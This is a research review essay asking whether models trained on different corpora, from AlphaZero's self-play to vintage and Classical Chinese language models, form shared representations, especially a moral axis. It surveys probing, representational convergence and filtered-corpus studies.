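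McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched this network for human chess concepts. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as one that gives 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written formula for judging positions, and the team wrote another 116. They fitted linear probes to every layer at many points in the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the probes on new positions. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

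The probes found many of the concepts. They predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Other probes detected whether a queen could be captured and whether the opponent threatened checkmate. Many concepts started to become readable around 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, and the timing was much the same in a second run. The team also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's forecast of the winner. After 128,000 steps, these contributions had settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns.

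The probes predicted some concepts poorly. Several of these concerned pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop's, and for a few concepts the accuracy was close to zero throughout. This may be partly because the method penalised probes for using many of the network's internal values at once, and information about pawns is spread across the board.

Among the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score were 12 cases where the probe was more favourable to White than Stockfish was, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because Stockfish's search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to account for some of the upcoming moves. The two programs have similar concepts of a good position, but the concepts differ where the programs use them differently.

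Training runs can also differ from one another when the game doesn't clearly favor one move. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a classic chess opening in which Black has two main replies that chess theorists consider about equally good. Two runs settled on a knight move, with probabilities of 93% and 89%, and two on a pawn move, with 89% and 86%.

This evidence is correlational, since the team did not change the network's hidden states to see whether its play changed. All the positions came from human games, so the results might differ for positions that people rarely reach.

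### Why chess is a favourable case

The rules of chess largely determine which concepts are worth representing. Every learner gets the same board, the same goal and a clear result at the end of each game. A rook controls more squares than a pawn whether or not anyone has written about it, so a player that fails to distinguish them will lose. The choice of concepts also favoured a match, because Stockfish's programmers had chosen them to help win games, which is also what AlphaZero trained to do. Nobody probed for elegance or sportsmanship, and self-play gives a program no obvious reason to form either concept.

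A learner without human data can also form concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human games, and extracted new concepts that four leading grandmasters then studied. Probes built from human examples would have missed those concepts. Similarly, if a learner classified conduct in its own way, a probe fitted to human moral judgments would find only the part that overlaps with ours.

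Morality, unlike chess, has no rules that determine a winner, so the chess result is a precedent for moral concepts only if some task rewards moral distinctions as reliably as chess rewards counting pieces.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader proposal that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so general-purpose models have fewer to choose from, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend to favour simple solutions.

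They prove a version of this for an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way, with nothing lost. One common type of model learns which observations tend to occur close together. It ends up giving two observations a and b the similarity

K(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

up to a constant. Suppose fire is present 10% of the time, smoke 10% of the time, and both together 8% of the time. The ratio is 0.08 / 0.01 = 8, and its logarithm is about 2.1. If every fire and every puff of smoke appears in both the photographs and the text, the probabilities are the same in both, so a model of either kind of data arrives at 2.1. Colours behave roughly like this in practice. Huh and colleagues found that models of text and statistics of image pixels both arrange colours much as human vision does.

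*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem for models that learn by matching different views of the same thing. Two such models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data comes from the same world and their training pairs up the same states of that world. Two models of the same world can still differ if their training pairs up states differently.

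Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when one kind of data lacks information that another has. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a photograph. Many moral concepts are also hard to photograph. A picture of a hand holding a wallet looks much the same whether the person is stealing it or giving it back. Huh and colleagues also note that special-purpose systems might not converge at all, since a shortcut may serve a narrow task better than a model of reality.

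### How much agreement there is between text and images

To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculated what share were the same. Better language models agreed more with vision models, including some trained only on images, so shared text cannot explain all the agreement. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that counts as strong agreement.

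*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score depends heavily on how many pictures are in the collection. One vision model and one language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 pictures and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour is likely to be the same in both models because few other cars are available. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't eliminate agreement. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Text and images therefore seem to produce the same broad categories, with different arrangements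 inside them.

Moral distinctions may well be among the fine ones. Robbing a sick neighbour and nursing him involve the same people in the same room, much as two photographs can show the same car. Agreement between models on cars and dogs would then be little evidence of whether they agree on robbery.

The reported growth in agreement is also disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models get higher similarity scores by chance, because they have wider hidden states and more layers to pick the best match from. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models, measured by CKA, from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near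 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the drop can be a side effect of how the correction handles the best-matching layers, so wider convergence remains an open question.

### What happens when the training data differ

Studies that vary the training data are more relevant to an experiment with matched twins. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models, including image classifiers, an image-generating model and language models, on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. The models' similarity generally rose with the overlap, which supports the shared-text explanation.

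But the task mattered too. In another experiment, two models trained on the same images of coloured shapes and digits, but with different labels. One model might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The more their labels had in common, the more similar the models became. Something similar happened with AlphaZero, where a shared task produced similar concepts without shared data.

The language experiment doesn't show how much two models would agree if they were trained on different literatures. Even with no overlap, the two models trained on different passages of Shakespeare or different stories from one collection, so their texts still shared an author or a kind of story. A model trained on Classical Chinese and one trained on Victorian English would have much less in common.

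Even a partial change of corpus can change how a model represents concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared 310-million-parameter models trained only on English with models also trained on a second language. Adding the second language changed where new English concepts fell along 50 fixed contrasts of meaning. The change was larger than the variation between English-only runs, though there was only one run for each bilingual mixture. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different training histories behaved almost identically, with accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%, but kept measurably different representations. An experimenter should therefore train several models on each corpus. If models trained on the same corpus differ in how they represent "cruel" as much as models trained on different corpora do, the corpus isn't the cause.

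### Translation without a dictionary

Some researchers have tried to translate between the internal representations of two models without any matched examples. This can succeed only if the models arrange their representations in recognisably similar ways. If it works, researchers could also compare a Chinese twin with an English one without a human translator.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single list of numbers. The researchers collected a million lists from each of two models, with no passage in common, and trained a translator between them. The translator had to produce lists that another network could not distinguish from real ones. Translating a list to the other model and back had to return the original, and lists that were close together had to stay close together.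 When the researchers dropped any one of these requirements for one pair of models, accuracy fell to zero.

They then tested whether the translated version of a new passage was closer to the correct match than to any other candidate. These are the ranges for pairs of models built on different underlying networks:

| Test material | Candidates | Correct match came first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
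| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Hospital records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, with one model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Random guessing would almost never succeed, so the first row is strong evidence of common structure. But both sets of passages came from the same dataset, and the models had learned from ordinary human text. Accuracy fell sharply for hospital records, which are much less like the material used to train the translator.

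Earlier work on single words found a similar limit. Researchers had shown that word representations learned separately in two languages could differ by little more than a rotation, and that this rotation could be found without any translated word pairs. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) repeated the procedure with parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. When the two languages' corpora came from different fields, accuracy was close to zero. For English and Japanese, which are distant languages, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) cite an accuracy of 0% in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They attribute it to a poor starting guess, which their method improves. A failed translation may therefore mean only that the method didn't find the common structure.

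*It's a (Blind) Match!* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) matched vision and language representations without paired examples in many of its test problems. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and do not extend to realistic collections. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small model trained on Wikipedia agreed more closely with a vision model than any of the language models tested did, though some were thousands of times larger. The small model's training method searches for pairs of texts that favour this agreement, so the result is better evidence of what a model can learn from human text than of what ordinary training produces.

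Twin models trained on Classical Chinese and Victorian English would learn from distant languages and different subject matter. Automatic translation between them would therefore be impressive if it worked, but its failure would be only weak evidence against a common moral concept.

### Beauty and pleasantness without emotion labels

The result closest to morality concerns people's emotional and aesthetic responses to natural images. *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (Graham, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the features of vision models with no body and no emotions accounted for more than half of the variation in these responses.

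*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) tested whether language accounts for human beauty ratings. It fitted linear predictors of the ratings to the features of vision models, language models and models trained on both. Models trained on images alone accounted for the vast majority of the explainable variance, which is the variance not due to noise in the ratings. One of them was SimCLR, which learns without labels by recognising altered copies of the same picture.

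So a model can hold most of the information needed to predict what people find beautiful without being trained on any text about beauty. This doesn't show that the model has a concept of beauty, because the researchers supplied human ratings when they fitted the predictor, and the predictor could combine features for flowers, sunlight and open water that the model had learned for other reasons. To show that beauty is special, researchers would have to fit the same predictor to arbitrary properties of the pictures and find that it did worse.

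A more basic objection is that people took the photographs. They photograph sunsets more often than drains, and they put the attractive part in the middle. A model trained on millions of such pictures learns from human preferences even though nobody labelled the pictures. This objection has some force, but it probably doesn't explain everything, because a security camera would also record the difference between a garden and a rubbish heap.

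Suitable models for a test already exist. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) describes three vision models built for comparison with brains. They have the same design, and each was trained from scratch on 10 million images. One was trained on ordinary human-centred pictures, one on satellite images and one on images of cells. Fitting predictors of beauty to all three would show how much the result depends on human photographers. If the satellite model did nearly as well as the one trained on ordinary pictures, human framing could not be the main explanation.

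### Which tasks would make a moral distinction useful

The concepts that reappeared generally helped with the learner's task, so whether to expect a moral concept depends on the learner. Telling a gift from a theft does not help a model of satellite images, so a moral axis there would be very surprising. It helps a model of human writing a great deal, because what characters do next often depends on who has wronged whom. This is true of almost any literature, so a moral axis in a model trained only on Classical Chinese would be roughly what one would expect from the chess result, and would support only the modest reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

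A test of the strong reading requires a learner that deals only with other agents. Such a learner gains from predicting which agents will cheat it, but for that it only needs to distinguish agents that are good for it from agents that are bad for it, which even a purely selfish learner could do. Tracking harm to third parties would be useful only if the harm affected what happened next, for instance because bystanders punished whoever caused it.

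The Ruy Lopez example suggests that the result would be mixed even then. A group may need some rule for dividing food, but dividing it equally might work about as well as dividing it by effort. Groups in separate runs of the same experiment could then all treat taking another's share as wrong but use different rules to set the shares.

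## Models trained on the texts of one period, language or tradition

The modest reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that models trained on very different literatures will all form a moral axis. Researchers have trained models on sixteenth-century books, old Polish newspapers and Classical Chinese, though mostly for purposes other than testing this prediction.

Some researchers retrained an existing model on the new corpus, which needs little compute or text. Others trained a model from random weights, which is the only way to be sure that a moral concept came from the new corpus.

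### The Moral Choice Machine

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, compared moral attitudes across five centuries of text. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. Google had trained it on web forums, question-and-answer sites, news and Wikipedia. To score an action, the researchers put it into a question such as "Should I kill people?" and measured whether the question lay closer to the positive or the negative answer:

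score = cos(question, "Yes, I should") − cos(question, "No, I should not")

Here cos stands for the cosine, and the final score is an average over ten ways of asking. Harming people scored −0.058.

The measure is crude. Describing the victims with seven pleasant adjectives, including "lovely" and "funny", raised the score for harming them to 0.019. Eating animal products scored lower than killing people. Across 100 verbs, the scores had a correlation of 0.73 with how pleasant each verb's associations were. The unpleasant verbs included "murder" but also "rot" and "suppurate", so the score probably reflects general good or bad associations more than moral ones.

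They then retrained the encoder separately on several corpora:

| Corpus | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Books from 1510 onwards, before 1700 | 1.4 million |
| Books, 1700–1799 | 3.4 million |
| Books, 1800–1899 | 231 million |
| Reuters news, 1987 | 0.1 million |
| Reuters news, 1996–97 | 11.7 million |
| Reuters news, 2008–09 | 12.1 million |
| Four religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries | 0.17 million |

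Killing people and stealing money ranked very low in every version, but the scores for other actions differed. Marrying and becoming a good parent ranked among the most positive actions when the training text was news from 1987 and 1996–97. With news from 2008–09, both ranked lower, while going to work and to school ranked higher. The score for eating meat fell over the same period. The version trained on religious books and constitutions ranked going to church 11th and gave trusting strangers a favourable score, unlike the versions trained on nineteenth-century books and recent news.

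One would expect this pattern if all human writing condemned killing and theft but differed about customs. The retrained versions could also have inherited it from the encoder they all started from, which already gave killing people a low score before any retraining. The religious books and constitutions contain only 168,000 sentences, far too few to teach a network English. Some of the actions never occur in the corpus, yet the retrained encoder still scored them, so those scores probably depend heavily on its earlier training.

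The shifts are better evidence about the corpora than the constants are. Versions that began with identical weights can differ only because of their retraining, although some of the difference could be random variation between runs. To test the constants, a researcher could retrain the encoder on text unrelated to conduct, such as seed catalogues. If killing people still ranked near the bottom, its low rank in the other versions would be no evidence about their corpora.

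### Eighteen historical versions of one modern model

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 18 historical language models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, to study whether AI systems could learn to follow and anticipate moral progress. They made each model by training Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, further on text from a single century. They then measured the models' values with 5,104 questions.

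The models therefore have the same limitation as the Moral Choice Machine, probably to a greater degree. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The historical text for all nine centuries comes to 38 gigabytes, or roughly 10 billion tokens. For every token of historical text, each model had already been trained on more than a thousand tokens of mostly modern text. The researchers then trained the models to follow instructions, using modern conversations that GPT-4 had selected because they had no moral or period content.

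Qiu and colleagues concede that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, which would be expected if the models mostly kept Llama 3's modern values. If the 16th-century and 21st-century models had the same moral axis, the most likely reason would be that both were built from Llama 3.

### Moral directions in five languages

Hämmerl and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared separate models of Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. Each was trained to predict text in its own language, so the models did not start from shared weights. The researchers put verbs with good and bad connotations into ten question templates and found the direction along which the models' representations of the resulting sentences varied most. Since only the verb changed, this direction mostly separated approved actions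 from disapproved ones.

The five models' scores correlated strongly, at 0.86 to 0.92 for every pair. But the researchers had first trained all five on translations of the same English dataset, which teaches a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without that training, most of the models showed no clear moral direction. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and human ratings.

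| Model | Before the shared training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Czech | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| English | −0.13 | 0.86 |
| German | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The shared training may have given the models a common moral direction, or it may only have taught them to summarise a whole sentence, which made an existing direction easier to find. The English model's initial score of −0.13 supports the second explanation. Its corpus contained plenty of moral language, so the score was probably low because the method read the model poorly, not because the model lacked the concept. The Chinese model scored 0.70 before the shared training. Giving the same training to networks with random weights would distinguish the two explanations, because those networks would have no existing direction to find.

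The test was also easy, because its statements were translated from English and not designed to bring out cultural differences. When the researchers gave the models a standard questionnaire about moral concerns, the scores did not match the average answers from any country in the comparison. The models also relied heavily on single words. A multilingual model rated the German phrase "Pures Gift" (pure poison) at 0.65, where 1 is very good, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present.

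### Models trained from scratch on old text

Vintage language models avoid the problem of inheritance because they start from random weights and learn only from text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, talkie-1930, which learned from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which learned mostly from books in Harvard's library.

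*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained three small Polish models, mostly on periodicals, for about $104 in total. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a model of Classical Chinese, China's written standard for some two thousand years.

| Model | Text | Parameters | Tokens in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | English, before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
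| Wieszcz-XIX, largest version | Polish, 1800–1918 | 349 million | 6.7 billion |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 983 million | 1.2 billion |

These models seem roughly confined to their periods. When Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one. Liu compared Lüshi-1840 with a modern model on Chinese annals compiled after 1840. Relative to the modern model, text about events after 1840 was 38% harder for Lüshi-1840 to predict than text about events up to 1820.

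Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same architecture and computing budget as talkie-1930 on modern web pages. The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language and arithmetic. The modern model did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that a reader in 1930 could not have answered roughly halved the gap.

This pair comes closer than any other to the experiment this subject needs, but the corpora differ in quality as well as date. All the pre-1931 text was transcribed by software from scanned pages. In the researchers' tests, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A weaker moral axis in talkie-1930 could therefore result from misread letters. Training a third model on web pages with artificial scanning errors would separate the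 effect of the errors from that of the period.

### What vintage models write about right and wrong

The published evidence on morality in these models comes from their generated text, not their hidden states. Kocur prompted the Polish models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase typical of newspapers at the time. The 107-million-parameter model continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office. The largest model produced text in the style of a demographic report, with made-up population figures that contradicted one another.

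Because that prompt invited prejudice, Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral prompts on the largest model. About 12% of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these 320 continuations and judged three prejudiced. If that sample is typical, a little over 1% of all continuations were prejudiced, but three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Five modern language models also judged an earlier version of the set, but the rates of prejudice they found differed by a factor of 6.3, so they didn't provide a reliable estimate.

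A model trained on literature with this kind of prejudice could have much the same moral axis as a modern model and still put whole groups of people at the wrong end of it. The tavern-keeper passage condemns a man for spreading drunkenness, as many modern readers would, but makes a false claim about who spreads it. Such prejudice therefore does not show that a model lacks a moral axis.

The fullest comparison of moral judgments comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The researchers had 240 people talk to either talkie-1930 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments, to test whether this would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who talked to talkie-1930 lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness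 and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 barely changed theirs.

To get the two models' own judgments, the researchers turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her, and had each model complete them with a verdict and a reason. Their verdicts were opposite on 10 of the 12 topics, including contraception, interracial marriage and same-sex relations.

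That figure is weak evidence against the idea that moral concepts reappear, because the researchers looked for contested topics. For one of their two sources, they ranked the candidate questions by how far public opinion had shifted. They say that the set is not a neutral sample of moral topics. Questions about robbing the sick and betraying friends might have produced almost complete agreement.

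The reasons in talkie-1930's responses are more informative than the verdicts. In these responses, hitting a misbehaving child was justifiable because it would prevent him from doing worse, and marriages between people of different races were unsuccessful because racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage". Both reasons appeal to values that a modern model's responses would also support, such as good behaviour and happy marriages, but the second also relies on a false belief about race. Some participants noticed that the responses endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted it when judging particular groups. These findings are compatible with a shared moral axis and different beliefs about the world. However, the researchers chose each response from about 25 samples, partly for its coherence and for how easily a participant could guess it, so the model may look more reasonable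 than it is.

### Later text and modern judges

Some later text gets into every vintage corpus, usually through wrong dates or modern editors' notes. The corpus for talkie-1930 should end in 1930, but the model can give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. When Luo and colleagues tested its conversational version on 1,025 events after 1930, its answers showed some correct knowledge of 0.9% of them, compared with 53% of earlier events.

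They also found TypewriterLM describing the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which it had learned about from a periodical catalogued under the year the series began instead of the year of the volume. Classical Chinese texts are harder to date because the main collections have no publication dates. For his first corpus, Liu dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Even the corrected corpus includes at least four books from after 1840 and 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic.

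Old books contain so much moral language that a few stray modern pages could hardly be the source of a moral axis. But those pages could make a vintage model's answers about race or women's work look more modern than the views of its period. Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts, because a researcher has to prompt the model for particular answers and judge them.

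A larger modern influence comes from the training that turns a vintage model into a conversational one. Levine and colleagues began this stage with questions and answers made from old sources, including etiquette manuals and collections of fables. They then trained talkie towards the answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the numbered lists common in web articles.

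This is another reason to look for a moral axis in base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. It is hard to know how much instruction tuning affected the Berlin verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues say in one appendix that their historical model was instruction-tuned and in another that it was not.

### The comparison that nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared moral directions between any of these vintage models, or between one of them and a modern model. Anyone with enough computing power could compare talkie-1930 with a modern model, because the base model and its web-trained twin are both on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie-1930 with GPT-5.5, which differs from it in size and training as well as period, and they recommend using the twin in future work.

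The comparison would need no new methods. Both models use English, so the researcher would not have to translate the test sentences but would have to change a few. The pair about a child's seatbelt, for example, would not work well on a model whose training text hardly mentions seatbelts in cars. There is only one model for each corpus, so the researcher could not tell how much two models trained on the same text would differ.

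A mismatch would be more informative than a match, at least if the control concepts matched, because it would mean that a century of social change can alter the moral axis itself and not just opinions about particular acts. A match would be less surprising, since the web contains the Bible, Shakespeare and many Victorian novels, and modern English writing descends from what people read in 1930.

### Galton's problem

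Anthropologists call a version of this difficulty Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs among some 350 peoples and argued that customs repeatedly found together must be causally connected. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If neighbouring peoples had copied a custom from one another, or inherited it from common ancestors, Tylor might have counted one case many times.

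It applies directly to models of different traditions. Suppose researchers train models on n traditions, and shared history gives the results an average correlation of ρ between any two. For estimating what the traditions have in common, the n results carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Traditions studied | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
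|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 8.7 | 2.0 |

If the correlation ρ between traditions is 0.5, any number of them provides no more evidence than two independent traditions would. Some traditions are more closely related than others, so a researcher gains more by adding one distant tradition than several close ones. Nobody knows ρ for moral writing, but it is probably not small for the corpora researchers have used so far. English and Polish writers in 1900 shared the Bible and much of Greek and Roman literature, and English libraries also held translations of Confucius and the Quran.

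Classical Chinese is the best available candidate for an independent tradition, but even Lüshi-1840's corpus is far from isolated. Buddhist and Daoist canons make up about 14% of it, and many of the Buddhist texts are translations from Indian languages. European influence had also reached China long before 1840. In 1595, for example, the Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci published a Chinese-language collection of European sayings about friendship.

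### Sixty human societies

The closest human counterpart to this experiment is a study by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They proposed that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and therefore predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property.

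They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages that called any of these behaviours good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, the behaviour was called good. The exception was an account from Chuuk in Micronesia, which described stealing openly from others as admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of them. So even there the approval seems to have been for bravery, which conflicted with respect for property.

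Curry and colleagues addressed Galton's problem by drawing their 60 societies from a standard sample that takes one society from each of 60 cultural areas, to reduce the effect of borrowing. The accounts of these societies are less independent than the societies themselves, because most of the anthropologists were outsiders trained in a small number of academic traditions, and they may have noticed and recorded conduct they already thought of as moral. The method also counts only what an author mentioned, so it shows that the seven behaviours are almost never considered bad, but not that every society values all of them.

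If the finding is right, two corpora with no documents in common can still both praise people who return favours and respect others' property. A model could then learn a very similar moral axis from either corpus just by predicting the text. This would count against the idea that models agree only because they were trained on the same documents, but it would not explain why human communities agree.

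The seven behaviours would also make a better test than the survey questions from the Berlin study. If models trained on texts from different periods have the same moral axis, their answers about returning favours should match even where their answers about married women's jobs differ. Deference to superiors would be especially interesting to test, since modern web text probably presents it less favourably than the books and newspapers of 1900 did.

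### How much text a tradition needs

A common rule of thumb in machine learning is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a fixed computing budget. The figures below apply this rule to several bodies of text. Those for the Analects and the Bible are rough, and each Chinese character counts as one token.

| Body of text | Tokens | Parameters it supports |
|---|---|---|
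| The Analects of Confucius | 16,000 | 800 |
| The King James Bible | 1 million | 50,000 |
| Buddhist and Daoist canons in Lüshi-1840 | 177 million | 9 million |
| Lüshi-1840's whole corpus | 1.3 billion | 64 million |
| Wieszcz-XIX's corpus | 6.7 billion | 335 million |
| TypewriterLM's corpus | 54 billion | 2.7 billion |
| talkie-1930's corpus | 260 billion | 13 billion |

A single scripture contains too little text to train a useful language model. The Analects would support a model with fewer parameters than one of the probes that researchers fit to models of ordinary size. The four religious books and 193 constitutions used for the Moral Choice Machine would not support a much larger one, which is presumably why nobody has trained a model on them from scratch.

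A model can be larger than the rule recommends, because it can go over the same text several times. Lüshi-1840 has about 15 times as many parameters as the rule recommends and went through its corpus almost five times. But repeating text helps much less than adding new text. In Kocur's experiments, a second pass through the corpus improved the models' predictions only about half as much as using the next larger model.

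Kocur's samples also give a rough idea of how large a model has to be. Both of the larger Polish models write grammatical sentences, but the one with 107 million parameters becomes incoherent about a scene within four lines, while the one with 349 million can keep it coherent. Judging conduct requires keeping track of who did what to whom, so the smaller of the two may be too weak for all but the shortest examples. A model with 9 million parameters, the size that the Buddhist and Daoist canons support together, would probably do worse.

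So there is enough text for a model of a whole written culture, such as Classical Chinese or nineteenth-century Polish, but probably not for a useful model of a single ethical tradition. However, the written cultures with the most text also borrowed the most from their neighbours. A Chinese corpus free of Indian influence would have to end before Buddhism arrived in about the first century. The surviving works from before then total only a few million characters, enough by the same rule for a few hundred thousand parameters.

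## Corpora with moral language removed and corpora from invented worlds

A model trained only on Classical Chinese or old Polish newspapers still learns from people who praised and blamed one another. To remove that influence, an experimenter can delete the moral language from an ordinary corpus or write a new corpus about a world without humans. Researchers have run deletion experiments on grammar, and their results give some idea of what to expect for morality.

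### Deleting a grammatical rule

In the sentence "a sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb agrees with "sketch", not "lights". Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, tested whether a model could learn this rule without seeing any sentence of that form. They took a sample of English Wikipedia and used grammar-labelling software to find and delete every sentence whose subject contained a phrase like "of lights", nearly a fifth of the total. They then trained models from random weights on the rest.

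The remaining text still contained examples of verbs agreeing with their subjects, and of phrases like "of lights" in other positions, as in "she bought a sketch of lights". A model could combine the two to infer the missing case. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) calls such examples indirect evidence, whereas direct evidence would be an example of the construction itself.

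Patil and colleagues built 15 such filters and trained 160 models with about 67 million parameters each. Half were transformers, the design behind today's language models, and half used an older design. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

On the constructions that a filter had removed, the transformers' accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, to 68.8%. Across the whole test, which mostly covered other constructions, the average change was close to zero. The results for individual filters varied a lot:

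| What the filter removed | Share of sentences removed | Transformer accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a phrase like "of lights" | 18.5% | 82% | 74% |
| Words like "ever" after "only" ("Only Bill would ever complain") | 0.09% | 92% | 63% |
| Certain uses of "she" and "herself" ("Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne") | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |

Removing fewer than one in a thousand sentences did much more damage than removing nearly a fifth of the sentences. The amount of text removed seems to matter less than whether the remaining text contains the same pattern in another form.

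A model can also lose knowledge without becoming less accurate. The models in the last row still got every pair right, but the average gap between the log probabilities of the two sentences fell from 8.3 to below 5. A test of a moral concept that was filtered from the corpus should therefore measure how far apart the model scores good and bad conduct, as well as whether it ranks them correctly.

### Whether morality is more like grammar or medicine

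Models do not recover everything from indirect evidence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removed individual words and word fragments about medicine. With this filter, models with 1.8 billion parameters needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine, and the filter worked better on larger models. The difference from grammar makes sense, because every page of English contains verbs that agree with their subjects, whereas text on other topics, such as cookery, gives no evidence about the right dose of a heart drug.

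A model trained without moral language could probably learn some parts of morality but not others. The general difference between helping and hurting shows in how people treat each other afterwards, so a model could recover it from stories with no moral vocabulary. Particular rules, such as which cousins may marry, are more like drug doses, which are hard to infer once the text stating them is removed. A filtered model might therefore form a moral axis and still know very little of any society's moral code.

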